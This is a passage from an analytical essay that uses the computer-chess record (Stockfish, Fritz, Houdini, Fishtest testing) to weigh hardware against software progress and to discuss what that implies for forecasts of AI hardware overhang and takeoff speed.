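The corrected shares are approximate, because a software gain measured on one machine may be larger or smaller on another. But they bring the calculation in rating points closer to the one in doublings, and software accounts for most of the progress in both.

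The measurements are also hard to reconcile. If three doublings of compute gave Stockfish 3 an extra 189 points and five doublings closed the whole gap, the last two must have added 190 points on the independent list or 442 in self-testing. That is 95 or 221 points per doubling, compared with an average of 63 for the first three. Engines normally gain less from each doubling as they get stronger, so the later doublings should have added fewer points than the earlier ones.

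Chance might explain the discrepancy with the independent list. Hippke's example is a match of 100 games, which has a standard error of about 25 rating points even if half the games are draws. If each of the five doublings had added the same amount, the first three would have closed 227 of the list's 379 points, which isn't far from the measured 189. By the self-testing figures, they would have closed about 379 of 631 points, and chance can't plausibly explain a discrepancy that large. All the games were also very short, at 30 seconds or less. Hippke assumed the result would hold for longer games and invited others to check.

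### Why self-testing inflates ratings

When a new version of Stockfish plays an older one, it wins by more than its improvement against other engines would suggest. For the versions Hippke compared, the gap between old and new was about two-thirds larger in self-testing than on the independent list. This is probably because the two versions evaluate positions similarly, so a small advantage in search or evaluation decides many games. The new version can't exploit that advantage as consistently against a different kind of engine, which has other strengths.

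The inflation can badly distort an estimate of compute gains, because each extra rating point multiplies the result. At 73 points per doubling of compute, 379 points convert into a factor of about 37, close to the 32 that Hippke measured directly. The 631 points from self-testing convert into a factor of 400. A forecaster who used the self-testing figure would overestimate the software gain more than tenfold.

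Before running the experiment, Hippke predicted that about 70% of progress came from algorithms. He based this partly on Stockfish having gained 700 points over about eight years at constant compute. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that this kind of record comes from Stockfish versions playing each other, which overstates the gain.

Christiano hoped to reduce the problem by finding how much compute makes two engines evenly matched. This comparison doesn't depend on the size of a rating gap, because the gap is zero. The two engines might still score differently against a third, so he suggested using one to check the result.

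Self-testing may also have affected the 1994 result, but in the other direction. In his 2021 repetition, Hippke gave one copy of Stockfish 8 half as much time as another, measured the loss in rating, and then kept halving the time and measuring again. If games between copies exaggerate each loss, the slowest copies were stronger than their calculated ratings. In that case, modern software could have matched Kasparov on a machine even slower than the 486.

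### Fritz and the 1995 championship

Christiano had asked for a comparison with Fritz because it won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995. Using graphs that Hippke produced for him, he compared it with Stockfish 8. He avoided newer versions of Stockfish because training their neural networks had taken a lot of computation. He concluded that someone with modern software could have won the championship with about a fiftieth of the compute the winner used. With modern hardware, they could have won while spending far less than a thousandth as much on compute.

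A 50-fold gain from software is 5.6 doublings, and a 1,000-fold gain from hardware is about ten. On this evidence, software accounted for at most 36% of the combined gain, and probably much less, because the hardware factor was well above 1,000. Christiano judged that software progress was several times less important than hardware progress by this measure, even though investment in software had grown much faster.

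Hippke's other results suggest that a factor of 50 is about right. Rebel 6 had a rating of 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, and Stockfish 8 reached 2,850 at the speed of a 486, a slower chip. The difference of 435 points is worth about six doublings, or a factor of roughly 60. This is a rough check, because the two ratings come from different sources and Rebel is a different engine from Fritz.

A factor of 50 over about twenty years means software efficiency grew by about 22% a year. The factor of 32 between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 took eight years, or about 54% a year. Software may have improved faster in the later period, but the two figures also come from different kinds of match. The Fritz comparison measures how little computing power a new engine needs to reach an old level of play, while the Stockfish comparison measures how much an old engine needs to reach a new level. Christiano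 pointed out that software looks far more important if the target is the level of 2015, because the old algorithms can hardly reach that level with any amount of hardware.

Calculating the adaptation factor requires both kinds of match between the same pair of engines. Hippke published results from one kind for the older engines and from the other for the two Stockfish versions, so dividing 32 by 50 would be meaningless, and the size of the adaptation remains unknown.

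### Other estimates of the split

Tom Adamczewski studied the same question in *The relative importance of hardware and software progress: evidence from computer chess* (2022). In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) report that he examined how engines improved with clock speed held fixed and found hardware roughly twice as important as software, which would give hardware two-thirds of the progress. Later in the same paper, they cite him alongside studies of other computing problems and write that hardware generally accounts for "slightly more" of the improvement. This second statement may describe the studies as a group, but if it describes his chess result, it would put hardware's share only a little above half.

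Clock speed is also an incomplete measure of hardware, because newer processors do more work in each clock cycle and have more cores. If an analysis adjusts for clock speed alone, the other hardware improvements get counted as software progress, and hardware's true share would be higher than the two-thirds that Adamczewski found.

Robert Hyatt, who had worked on chess programs for decades, reached a similar split using a different method. In 2010 he compared versions of his engine Crafty and attributed about two-thirds of the gains to hardware and one-third to software, according to *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (VandeWettering, 2014).

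The balance looks very different for more recent years. Uski's *Software vs hardware* quotes an estimate by a Stockfish developer known as Vondele. By that estimate, Stockfish 2 on a top processor from 2010 would need to run more than 4,000 times longer to match the analysis of a version from around 2022 on a top processor of that year. The processors had become only about 10 times faster, so software would account for the remaining factor of more than 400. Counted in doublings, that is nearly three-quarters of the progress.

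Hyatt's estimate of two-thirds for hardware and Vondele's of three-quarters for software could both be correct, because they cover different periods and use different methods. Hyatt's comparison ended in 2010, just as Vondele's began. Vondele's also measures progress at a modern level of play, which favours new software, and includes an engine with a trained neural network. Forecasters therefore can't apply either share to AI as a constant.

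### Does AI have ten years of unused hardware?

Hippke used chess to measure hardware overhang, which occurs when existing hardware could support much better performance than current software achieves on it. If today's AI programs are similarly inefficient, someone who found better algorithms could build a far more capable system without waiting for new chips. Hippke expected future algorithms to use today's hardware 100 to 1,000 times more efficiently.

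The first part of this argument is convincing for chess. A 486 could play much better chess than the programs of 1994 got out of it, and this is true even if the ratings are off by 100 points and the factor is 50 instead of 100.

But nobody could have used that potential in 1994, because the program did not exist. Programmers took more than twenty years to write Stockfish 8, and for most of that time they had faster computers to test their ideas on. The best engines improved fairly steadily, and even the 2008 jump equaled only about four years of ordinary progress. Chess shows that a large overhang can exist for decades without anyone suddenly closing it. An AI project could still close one quickly if it found many improvements at once, but the chess record contains no example.

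Hippke also described an overhang that arises because training a neural network takes far more computation than running it. A developer with enough computers to train a powerful AI system could then run many copies on slower machines. His chess experiment doesn't measure this effect, since he tested how well a finished engine plays at different speeds. He warned that old hardware may be unable to run new AI systems if they need large memories or specialised processors. The overhang would then be smaller until manufacturers had made enough suitable machines.

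### What would a twenty-year lead in software be worth?

Christiano concluded from the Fritz comparison that a chess project sent back in time with twenty years of software progress could have matched the leader while spending 50 times less on compute. He considered this relevant to the speed of AI takeoff, meaning how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A project that gained a large lead in software would have a big advantage, but a rival with 50 times the computing budget could cancel it.

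The project would probably spend as much as everyone else rather than use its lead to save money. That would give it the equivalent of 5.6 extra doublings of compute. At 73 rating points per doubling, the lead would be worth about 410 points. This is enough to score around 91% against the previous leader, which is near-total dominance in chess. Whether an equivalent lead in AI would be decisive depends on how much better a system becomes with 50 times the compute, which chess ratings don't measure.

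The factor of 50 depends heavily on which leading engine is used for comparison. Christiano noted that it would be much larger for Deep Blue. On Moravec's estimate of Deep Blue's speed, Stockfish 8 needs about 15,000 to 44,000 times less compute than Deep Blue to play at Kasparov's level. It needs about 220 times less than Deep Junior did in 2003. These conversions are crude, but measurement error is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Deep Blue used its enormous computing power less efficiently than the best desktop programs used theirs, so comparing later software with Deep Blue makes the improvement look larger.

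The winner of a championship is also not necessarily the strongest program. On its way to the 1995 title, Fritz beat a prototype of Deep Blue. According to *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines*, the prototype made a crucial mistake as it left its book of prepared openings and had to rely on its own search. If it had played a different move, the baseline for the time-travel example might have been a machine with far more computing power. Christiano preferred Fritz because he wanted to avoid comparing an expensive old machine with a cheap modern one. But a leading AI developer might resemble IBM's team more than the makers of a desktop program.

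A software lead that took twenty years to build in chess would also take much less time in AI, where software has improved much faster than it did between Fritz and Stockfish 8. At the rates in the International AI Safety Report 2026, AI developers would gain a factor of 50 from better software in roughly two to six years.

Finally, newer software might not work well on older computers. Erdil and Besiroglu apply Christiano's point about adaptation to machine learning, with an example from image recognition. The researcher Andrej Karpathy tried replacing a 1989 network with a miniature version of a modern design, the Vision Transformer, using the same amount of compute. The modern design performed poorly at that scale, although much larger versions are among the best image classifiers. Karpathy did cut the old network's error rate by more than half using other modern techniques, without extra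 compute or data. If twenty years of AI research were sent back in time, some of it would likewise be useful immediately, while the rest would be useful only once bigger computers were available.

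## Why does the software share depend on the level of play?

In Christiano's comparison of Fritz with Stockfish 8, software's contribution looked minor at the 1995 level of play and dominant at the 2015 level. This happens because each doubling of compute adds fewer rating points as play improves. If a new program is 100 points better than an old one, the old one needs only a little extra hardware to catch up at a low level of play, but much more at a high level.

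### What a doubling of compute buys

The most thorough measurements come from *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, a 2013 forum thread. Kai Laskos played the engine Houdini 3 against itself, letting one copy search twice as many nodes per move as the other. With 4,000 nodes against 2,000, the copy that searched more was 303 points stronger. With about 4 million against 2 million, it was only 79 points stronger. The first six matches had 5,000 games each, and the later ones had 1,000 or 2,000. Laskos then ran a three-day match with 16 million nodes against 8 million, and the gain was 68 points.

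He found a rule of thumb that fits the whole series well:

points per doubling ≈ 18,100 / (ln N)²

N is the number of nodes per move before the doubling. The formula gives 313 points at the bottom of the ladder and 71 at the top.

Other engines show the same decline. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Match Statistics*, Andreas Strangmüller doubled the thinking time of Komodo 9.3 eight times and played 3,000 games at each step. The first doubling, from 10 seconds a game to 20, added 144 points, while the last, from about 21 minutes to 43, added 51. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a neural-network engine that gained 137 points when its search grew from 10,000 to 100,000 positions per move, or about 41 per doubling.

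The gain per doubling falls even further for Stockfish 8 in Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. The engine gained 335 points when its search grew from about 4,300 to 8,500 nodes a move, but only 14 when it grew from 8.7 to 17.5 million. That last figure comes from only 100 games. If two-thirds of them were draws, as in Houdini's games at that search size, the standard error is about 20 points, so the true gain could be zero or 50. The last four doublings added 97 points in total, and their average of 24 is a safer estimate for large searches.

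Better software also reduces the value of extra compute. *Useful data*, a collection of test results from the Stockfish project, includes a tournament between nine versions of the engine in games lasting a few seconds. Stockfish 7 gained 38 points from 20% more thinking time, while Stockfish 15 gained about 25. Both had the same time limit, but Stockfish 15 already played much better.

The decline doesn't extend to the smallest searches. Blass (2018), in *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, found that going from 100 to 200 nodes gained Stockfish only 40 points, while going from 3,125 to 6,250 gained it 286. A search of 100 positions covers so little that doubling it hardly helps. These searches are far smaller than those of any engine that matters for the hardware question.

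Thompson and colleagues fitted a constant 73 points per doubling to more than sixty years of chess programs, even though the gain for every individual engine falls as compute grows. Their line runs through different programs, and the later ones had better software as well as more compute. Each new program started a higher curve, so the line through all of them can stay straight while each curve flattens. Houdini 3 gains about 73 points per doubling only between roughly 4 and 16 million nodes per move. Applying the historical average to one engine like this overstates the gain from extra hardware above that range and understates it below.

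### How much hardware is 100 points worth?

If a doubling of compute adds g points, a software gain of 100 points is worth 2^(100/g) times the compute.

| Engine and search size | Points per doubling | Draws | Compute equivalent of 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houdini 3, 2,000 to 4,000 nodes | 303 | 16% | 1.26× |
| Houdini 3, 128,000 to 256,000 nodes | 136 | 43% | 1.7× |
| Houdini 3, 2 to 4 million nodes | 79 | 61% | 2.4× |
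| Komodo 9.3, 21 to 43 minutes a game | 51 | 77% | 3.9× |
| Stockfish 8, average of top four doublings | 24 | not given | 18× |
| Stockfish 8, top doubling alone | 14 | not given | about 140× |

A forecaster could describe the same 100-point patch as equivalent to 26% more compute or to 140 times as much. The 140 is probably much too high, because when g, the gain per doubling, is small, a small error in it changes the factor a lot. If the true gain from the top doubling were 50 points, the factor would be 4.

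A separate experiment supports a figure nearer 18. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, a hobbyist ran Stockfish 13 with and without its neural network. At 64 million nodes per move, the network was worth about 100 points, and the version without it needed 16 times as many nodes to match it. That is 25 points per doubling of nodes, almost the same as Hippke's average.

The table assumes that the patch is worth 100 points at every level of play, but a patch may also add fewer points when engines search deeply. If its gain shrank in proportion to the gain from a doubling, the hardware equivalent would stay the same, and the sharp increase in the last column would come entirely from the assumption.

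Christiano's method can test this by giving the old program more time until the two versions score equally. *Useful data* reports this test for Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17. In games of 10 seconds plus a small increment per move, Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as long to match the newer version. In games of one minute, it needed about 16 times as long. The second figure is partly an extrapolation, because the largest handicap in the published results is 8 times, and Stockfish 17 was still ahead with that handicap. In its release announcement, the Stockfish team used the lower figure and promised users analysis "at least 6 times faster".

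The neural network's benefit varies more with search size. Below about 700 or 800 nodes per move, Stockfish 13 played no better with the network than without it. At large search sizes, the network reduced the number of nodes needed for the same strength by a factor of 16. The old evaluation runs about twice as fast, so the saving in time is closer to a factor of 8. An analyst who tested the network only with tiny searches would have found no software progress.

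Between modern engines, even a very large time handicap may not cancel the advantage of better software. *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre* reports a match in which Houdini 6 had 15 minutes a game and Stockfish 18 had 9 seconds. Stockfish won 41 games, lost 10 and drew 49. The margin is uncertain after only 100 games, but for that pair at that level of play, better software more than made up for having a hundredth of the time.

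### Draws hide part of the improvement

Draws become more frequent as engines improve, and they pull scores towards 50%. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly better, but its score of 58.5% corresponds to a lead of only about 60 Elo points. The developers add that games between top engines from balanced openings are now approaching 100% draws, especially with long thinking times.

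Calculating ratings from decisive games alone shows how much of the decline comes from draws. Adam Hair did this for the engine Gaviota in the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*. Between 2,000 and 128,000 nodes, the gain per doubling fell from 194 points to 124 with draws included, but only from 265 to 245 without them.

The same calculation on Laskos's win and loss counts shows that draws explain only part of the decline. Without draws, Houdini's gain per doubling still falls from 416 points at the bottom of the ladder to 268 at 256,000 nodes, so something else must be reducing it. Between 256,000 and 16 million nodes, it falls only to 234, while the ordinary rating gain halves. Draws therefore account for most of the decline in the upper half of the ladder. In Blass's match between 102 million nodes and 51 million, the larger search won 11 games and lost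 3, about the same ratio as Houdini's at 16 million. It gained only 28 points because the other 86 games were draws.

One participant in *Doubling of time control*, the thread where Strangmüller published his Komodo results, saw this as "a fundamental flaw in the Elo model". He argued that an engine that thinks for an hour plays better moves than one that thinks for a second, and that more careful play on both sides produces more draws. This is a fair objection to using Elo to measure move quality. But the formula is meant to predict scores, and it does so correctly when it gives nearly the same rating to two engines that nearly always draw.

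Testers can recover much of the hidden difference by choosing other starting positions. H. G. Muller proposed in the Gaviota thread that games should start from positions that are nearly won or lost, where a slightly better move changes the result. Stockfish's developers now use openings that favour one side. From such openings, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 165 points in ten-second games and 164 in one-minute games. From more balanced openings, it led by 108 and 72 points respectively. Depending on the openings used, a forecaster could conclude that the software gain stays the same in longer games or that it shrinks by a third.

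### Programs built for smaller searches

Stockfish 14 needed 6 times as long to match the newer version in short games and 16 times as long in longer ones. Draws can't explain this difference, because both figures compare the two versions at equal strength. The newer version must make better use of a large search.

One reason is that newer versions grow their search trees more slowly. *Useful data* lists how many nodes each version needs to reach a given depth from the starting position. Stockfish 10 needs about 7 times as many as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 20, 21 times as many to reach depth 30 and 338 times as many to reach depth 49. These ratios overstate the difference in strength, because newer versions skip more moves and so do not search completely to their nominal depth. But they show how a small reduction at each step compounds as the search deepens. That reduction would have made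 little difference on the machines of Stockfish 10's day, which could not search to depth 49.

Programmers also tune their engines for the search sizes they can practically test. A commenter on Hippke's experiment asked whether the flattening came from chess itself or from developers optimising for smaller searches. The reply was that prestigious tournaments reward strength at many millions of nodes per move, while most testing uses very short games at a few million. Nobody tries to make the engine good below that, which may explain part of the steep climb at low node counts.

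A plateau can therefore reflect the limits of one engine rather than the limits of chess. Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480 [Leela's Limit Reached]*, reported that a network for Leela Chess Zero gained only 1 to 7 points for each doubling of search above 400,000 nodes per move. Other engines and later networks have since played better chess, so the plateau came from that network's limited ability to turn more search into better moves.

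### How near is perfect play?

No engine can outplay one that never makes a mistake, so gains from both hardware and software must eventually stop. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), by the computer scientist Ed Felten, illustrates this limit with a calculation. If a player errs on 1% of its moves and a game lasts 50 moves, it makes a mistake about once every two games. If it draws the faultless games and loses the others, it scores 25% against a perfect opponent, which puts it less than 200 Elo points behind.

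Felten relied on Regan's estimate that perfect play has a rating of about 3,600. Regan obtained it by relating players' ratings to their error rates and extrapolating to zero errors. In *truth from zero* (2017), he defended a ceiling of 3,500 to 3,600, which he acknowledged many people consider low. His intuitive argument was that a slightly randomised version of a champion program could score at least 10 to 15% against any strategy. A score of 10 to 15% corresponds to a gap of 300 to 380 points. Adding that gap to 3,226, the rating he preferred for Stockfish at the time, puts perfect play between about 3,530 and 3,610.

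Laskos got a much higher figure by extending his Houdini curve to unlimited search. He estimated perfect play at 4,870, then at 4,810 after adding the last match. Another forum member applied the rule of thumb to the same data and got a little under 4,600. In *Doubling of time control*, Laskos later estimated from the Komodo results that extra time would stop helping, and every game would be a draw, at 3,700 to 3,800, about 1,000 points below his earlier estimate.

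Some of the disagreement comes from differences between rating lists. Felten put Stockfish at around 3,400 within weeks of Regan's figure of 3,226, and Stockfish's developers report that version 15.1 had over 4,000 on some lists. That doesn't refute Regan, because his ceiling applies only to a scale close to the human one. There is stronger evidence against Felten's expectation that growth would level off within a few years, at least in fast games. *time odds matches* reports that Komodo Dragon 2.5 still gained 55, 47, 44 and 34 points from successive doublings of its time between one second and sixteen.

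Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, claimed that top engines now gain almost nothing from doubled speed. He gave no measurements, and whether he is right depends on the opening and the time limit. Nearly 100% of games with balanced openings and long time limits are drawn, which suggests that he is roughly right under those conditions.

That still wouldn't mean that the engines play perfectly. Many inferior moves preserve a draw, so two imperfect engines can keep drawing without either exploiting the other's mistakes. "Perfect" is also ambiguous. A player that never turns a drawn position into a lost one, but picks at random among the moves that hold the draw, might rarely beat a good engine. Another player that also never makes a losing mistake, but sets its opponent difficult problems, could win more often and have a much higher rating.

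### A toy model of the crossover

A comment below Christiano's Fritz graphs turns the flattening curve into a model of the whole history. If C is compute and t is time, with all constants left out:

Elo = log(log C) + t

The first term is the contribution of hardware, and the double logarithm makes each doubling worth less than the one before. The second is software, which adds points at a constant rate. Suppose that compute grows exponentially, so that C = e^t. Then log C = t, and the formula becomes:

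Elo = log t + t

Its rate of growth is:

dElo/dt = 1/t + 1

Hardware contributes 1/t and software contributes 1, so hardware's share of current progress is 1/(1 + t). That share is 80% at t = 0.25, 50% at t = 1 and 20% at t = 4. Hardware dominates early because each doubling adds many points. Later doublings come at the same pace but add fewer points, while software's contribution stays the same. The units of t are arbitrary, so we can't use the model to date the point at which software overtakes hardware.

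The commenter guessed the formula by looking at the graph and cautioned that other problems may scale differently. Laskos's data allow a rough check of the hardware term. Under the formula, the gain per doubling is proportional to 1/log C, so it should have halved between 2,000 and 8 million nodes. It fell by a factor of 4.5, which is why Laskos's rule of thumb squares the logarithm. This suggests that the formula overstates the gains from hardware at high levels of play, and that the shift towards software should be sharper than it predicts.

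The assumption that software adds points at a constant rate is harder to defend. Programmers can't keep up that rate near a ceiling, and the shrinking lead of Stockfish 17 from balanced openings suggests that draws affect both hardware and software progress. If software gains in points fell as fast as hardware gains, the shares would stop changing. The model agrees with the estimates by Hyatt and Vondele, who credited hardware with most of the progress before 2010 and software with most of it afterwards, but their methods differed too much for this to be a real test.

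### Does linear Elo mean slow progress?

Felten also wrote the earlier Princeton CITP post that took the linear rise in chess ratings as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He reasoned that if designing better AI systems is like chess, exponentially better designers might achieve only linear improvements in their designs. In his formula, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Over time T, it would grow roughly in proportion to T log T, only slightly faster than linearly.

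When readers objected that linear growth in Elo is really exponential improvement, Felten agreed that there is no mathematical reason to prefer either scale. He defined an "ExpElo" rating, the exponential of Elo, which predicts results from the ratio of two ratings instead of the difference. It makes the same predictions as Elo, but its graph curves upwards where the Elo graph is straight.

Felten considered Elo the natural choice because chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. This shows that Elo is convenient for sorting human players, but not that a step from 3,200 to 3,400 is the same amount of intelligence as a step from 1,200 to 1,400. One reader, Sami Liedes, objected that chess results only rank players by ability, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten agreed that this was arguably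 correct for chess, but thought other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition.

Error rates don't settle the matter either. A drop from 2% to 1% can be described as one percentage point or as a halving, and which description is more useful depends on how much harm the errors do. Suppose an AI system has to complete 100 steps in a row without a mistake. Raising its odds of success on each step tenfold, from 1:1 to 10:1, adds 400 Elo points, but the system still almost never finishes. Raising them from 99:1 to 990:1 adds the same 400 points, but the chance of finishing rises from 37% to about 90%. So neither Elo nor ExpElo measures the value of the improvement.

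Testing Felten's argument about self-improvement requires another measure, namely how much a more capable system speeds up the design of its successor. Chess ratings don't measure this, because none of the engines in the record designed other engines. The straight line on the chess graph is therefore only weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, and redrawing it as an exponential doesn't make it evidence for one.

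Indexes of AI capability have some of the same problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many tests into one scale by assuming that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the test's difficulty. The Elo formula uses the same kind of curve, and a straight line on either scale does not necessarily mean that intelligence is growing steadily. Individual tests also have ceilings. When two models score close to 100%, a large difference in ability can look small, as it does between engines that keep drawing. Test designers can add harder questions, much as Stockfish's developers chose unbalanced openings, but each new set changes what the index measures. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* warns that measuring intelligence numerically to support claims of exponential growth is "fraught with complexity".

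Forecasters can avoid choosing a measure of performance by comparing the compute needed to perform equally well. In short games, Stockfish 14 needed 6 times as long to match Stockfish 17, and that factor is the same whether the tester measures strength in Elo, ExpElo or percentages. Forecasters still have to state the level at which the comparison holds, because the factor was 16 for the same two engines in longer games, and software gains for language models can also depend on scale.

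## What difference do a fixed objective and cheap mass testing make?

Stockfish's developers make much of their progress in steps too small for any player to notice. They can do this because chess has three advantages that most research lacks. The objective never changes, so an engine from 1995 and one from 2026 can play each other under the same rules. The result of a game is exact, and a test game takes seconds of computing. Volunteers lend the project enough computers to play hundreds of millions of games a year. Forecasters who apply the chess record to AI need to know how much of the progress depended on these conditions.

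### Only the result is exact

The rules of chess determine whether a game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. An engine's evaluation of a position is only an estimate, according to Stockfish's FAQ. Stockfish's developers fit the evaluation to the results of past games. A score of 1.00 now means that Stockfish would win half its games from that position against an equally strong opponent, with about a minute per player. The percentage would be different against another opponent or at another speed.

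Stockfish's neural network also learns from estimates. The developers trained the network for Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela Chess Zero network. Some of those scores must be wrong, but the developers can still check whether the new network wins more games than the old one.

An exact result can also be a very noisy measure of strength. An engine that is 2 Elo points stronger than its opponent scores 50.3% on average, so one game is almost no evidence of which is better. To save time, Fishtest ends some games early when the engines' evaluations make the outcome look clear, so a few of its results depend on estimates.

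### How Fishtest judges a patch

Stockfish's developers have tested proposed changes on Fishtest, a volunteer computing network, since early 2013. Volunteers install a small program that plays test games in the background on their computers. Fishtest had 2,226 testers by July 2024, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki.

A developer with an idea edits a copy of Stockfish's source code and submits the patch to the server. In its guide *Creating my first test*, Stockfish asks contributors to submit each idea separately, so that a good change can't hide a bad one. According to Stockfish, each volunteer's computer downloads the current version, the patched version and a collection of openings. It compiles both engines, plays a batch of games between them and uploads the results.

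The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, so an opening that favours White helps both equally. The server analyses the results in pairs, which have five possible outcomes, from two losses to two wins. It also checks for computers whose results differ suspiciously from the others'.

The server uses a sequential probability ratio test to decide when to stop. The test compares two hypotheses, for example that the patch gains nothing and that it gains 2 points. As the results come in, the server calculates how likely they would be under each hypothesis and takes the logarithm of the ratio. The patch passes if this number reaches 2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. Since e^2.94 is about 19, the games continue until the results are about 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. If one of the two hypotheses is true, the chance of a wrong verdict is about 5%.

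A patch must normally pass a test in short games and then another in longer ones. Developers set the bounds lower for patches that simplify the code, because they only need to show that removing something does no appreciable harm. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the following bounds, which tests from 2026 still use.

| Test | Time for each engine | Gains compared, in normalized Elo |
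|---|---|---|
| Short games | 10 seconds plus 0.1 per move | 0 and 2 |
| Long games | 60 seconds plus 0.6 per move | 0.5 and 2.5 |
| Simplifications, at both speeds | As above | −1.75 and 0.25 |

Normalized Elo measures a gain relative to the spread of the results. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, this makes the expected length of a test depend only on the test's bounds, whatever the openings or the share of draws. In one large sample of short games from May 2026, 2 normalized points equaled about 1 ordinary Elo point.

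Even a patch that passes both tests may not get in, because the maintainers can reject it for making the code too complicated. Most ideas fail earlier. The Stockfish project reports that its developers tested nearly 13,000 changes for Stockfish 15 and kept the best 200, or about one in 65. Volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games in the year before that release. By late 2026, the total since 2013 had passed 10 billion.

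With so many attempts, some useless patches will pass by luck, but the second test removes most of them. If all 13,000 changes had been worthless and had gone through both standard tests, about 650 would have passed in short games, and only about 8 of those would have passed again in long ones. The real number of neutral changes that passed was probably higher, because the tests for simplifications are designed to let them through.

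### How many games does it take to detect 2 Elo?

A gain of 2 ordinary Elo points raises the expected score by 0.00288, from 50% to just under 50.3%. Suppose we want a 5% chance of accepting a useless patch and a 5% chance of missing one that gains 2 points. If we fix the number of games in advance, we need:

games = 2 × (1.645 + 1.645)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gain in score, 0.00288, and σ is the standard deviation of the average score in a pair of games. The factor of 2 converts pairs into games, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution. A test of 55,742 short games in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026), one of a series of pages on Stockfish's development versions, gives a σ of about 0.179. With that value, the formula gives about 84,000 games. If we treated every game as independent, we would need about twice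 as many.

Fishtest's sequential test can stop earlier when the evidence is clear. On the same figures, it would pass a patch worth 2 points after about 60,000 short games on average. At roughly half a minute each, the games would take one processor core three weeks, but 10,000 cores could finish them in a few minutes.

Actual tests are similar in size. One change in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250817-2046* (2025) needed 60,796 and 24,914 games to pass its two tests. Tests take longer when the true gain lies near the middle of the bounds. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026) reports that the developers used 203,424 short games and 253,488 long ones to check that a change to the engine's search did no appreciable harm.

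Few programmers could do this much testing alone. A participant in the forum thread *How many concurrent games for testing?* thought it almost impossible to run enough games on a six-core laptop for most changes to pass in a reasonable time. Six cores would need nearly four days to play 60,000 short games and about three weeks to play the same number of long ones. At one success in 65 attempts, a lone developer could wait years for a handful of improvements. John Kominek, a participant in *The future of computer chess*, described Stockfish's testing resources as effectively a supercomputer cluster, although most people run the finished engine on a laptop or a phone.

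### Even in chess, someone chooses the test

The aim is always to win, but the developers still have to decide which games to test. The May 2026 change came from tuning a group of numerical settings. Fishtest usually does this by shifting the settings slightly in opposite directions in two copies of the engine, playing a pair of games between them, and adjusting the settings a little towards the winner's. With enough games, this works even if the developer has no theory about the right values.

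The new settings passed two tests in very long games, one after 78,172 games and the other after 44,360. In the 55,742 short games, they seemed to make Stockfish about 1.5 points weaker, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. The developers accepted the change because they cared more about long games. The change is a small example of adaptation to larger computers, since it helps only when the engine has time for a deep search.

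Developers also changed which openings they used, as balanced ones began to lead almost always to draws. These adjustments are minor compared with a change of goal, and the definition of a win stayed the same. But they mean that people can still disagree about what counts as progress, even with a fixed objective.

### Which way does each advantage bias a forecast?

Chess developers can score games exactly and with few resources, so they can find very small gains and add them up. This probably makes chess a misleadingly favourable example of algorithmic progress. The number of games needed to detect a gain rises with the inverse square of its size. A developer who can run only 840 games, rather than 84,000, can reliably detect a gain of 20 points but not one of 2. If doubling compute is worth 50 points, a 2-point patch is worth only 2.8% more compute, but 25 such patches are worth a doubling.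 In a field where tests are noisier or need more resources, researchers would miss many of these gains or adopt changes that don't work.

Volunteers strengthen this effect by making so many tests possible. Stockfish gained about 120 rating points in the year after Fishtest began. Grace found that leading engines gained about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007, including gains from faster hardware. Mass testing may not account for all of the difference, because Fishtest also attracted new contributors and the developers may have had a backlog of untested good ideas.

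The fixed objective helps past work stay useful. A search technique that helped engines win more games in 2013 may still be useful in 2026, whereas an improvement to an AI system may become less useful when developers start training for a different purpose. So forecasters who extrapolate from chess may overestimate how well gains accumulate elsewhere. But a new goal also gives researchers new and often easy problems to solve, while chess programmers have worked on the same problem for more than seventy years and have used most of the easy ideas they know of.

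Chess programming is also a small field with little money, and volunteers do much of the work on Stockfish. AI companies can pay thousands of researchers and buy far more computers. The maturity and small budget of chess programming both suggest that its progress understates how fast software can improve in a young, well-funded field.

The measured rates suggest a field's youth and funding can matter more than cheap mass testing. Hippke's comparison of Stockfish 3 with Stockfish 13 covers 2013 to 2021, almost exactly the first eight years of Fishtest, and implies that software efficiency grew by about 54% a year. The International AI Safety Report 2026 says algorithmic efficiency in AI grows 2 to 6 times a year, or by 100% to 500%. Estimates for AI vary widely, and the two fields measure efficiency differently, but a forecaster who had applied the chess rate to AI would probably have guessed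 too low.

Mass testing may also make progress look smoother in chess than in other fields. When a release combines 200 small improvements, a few lucky or unlucky ones hardly affect the total. A field that depends on a few expensive experiments could make no progress for a year and then jump. The steady chess record is therefore weaker evidence against sudden progress in AI than it appears. *Estimating Idea Production* shows a jump even in Stockfish's record, in 2020, when the developers added the neural network. The idea for this change, Stockfish's largest single step, came from programmers of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and not from testing thousands of small changes to Stockfish.

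### Testing an idea in AI

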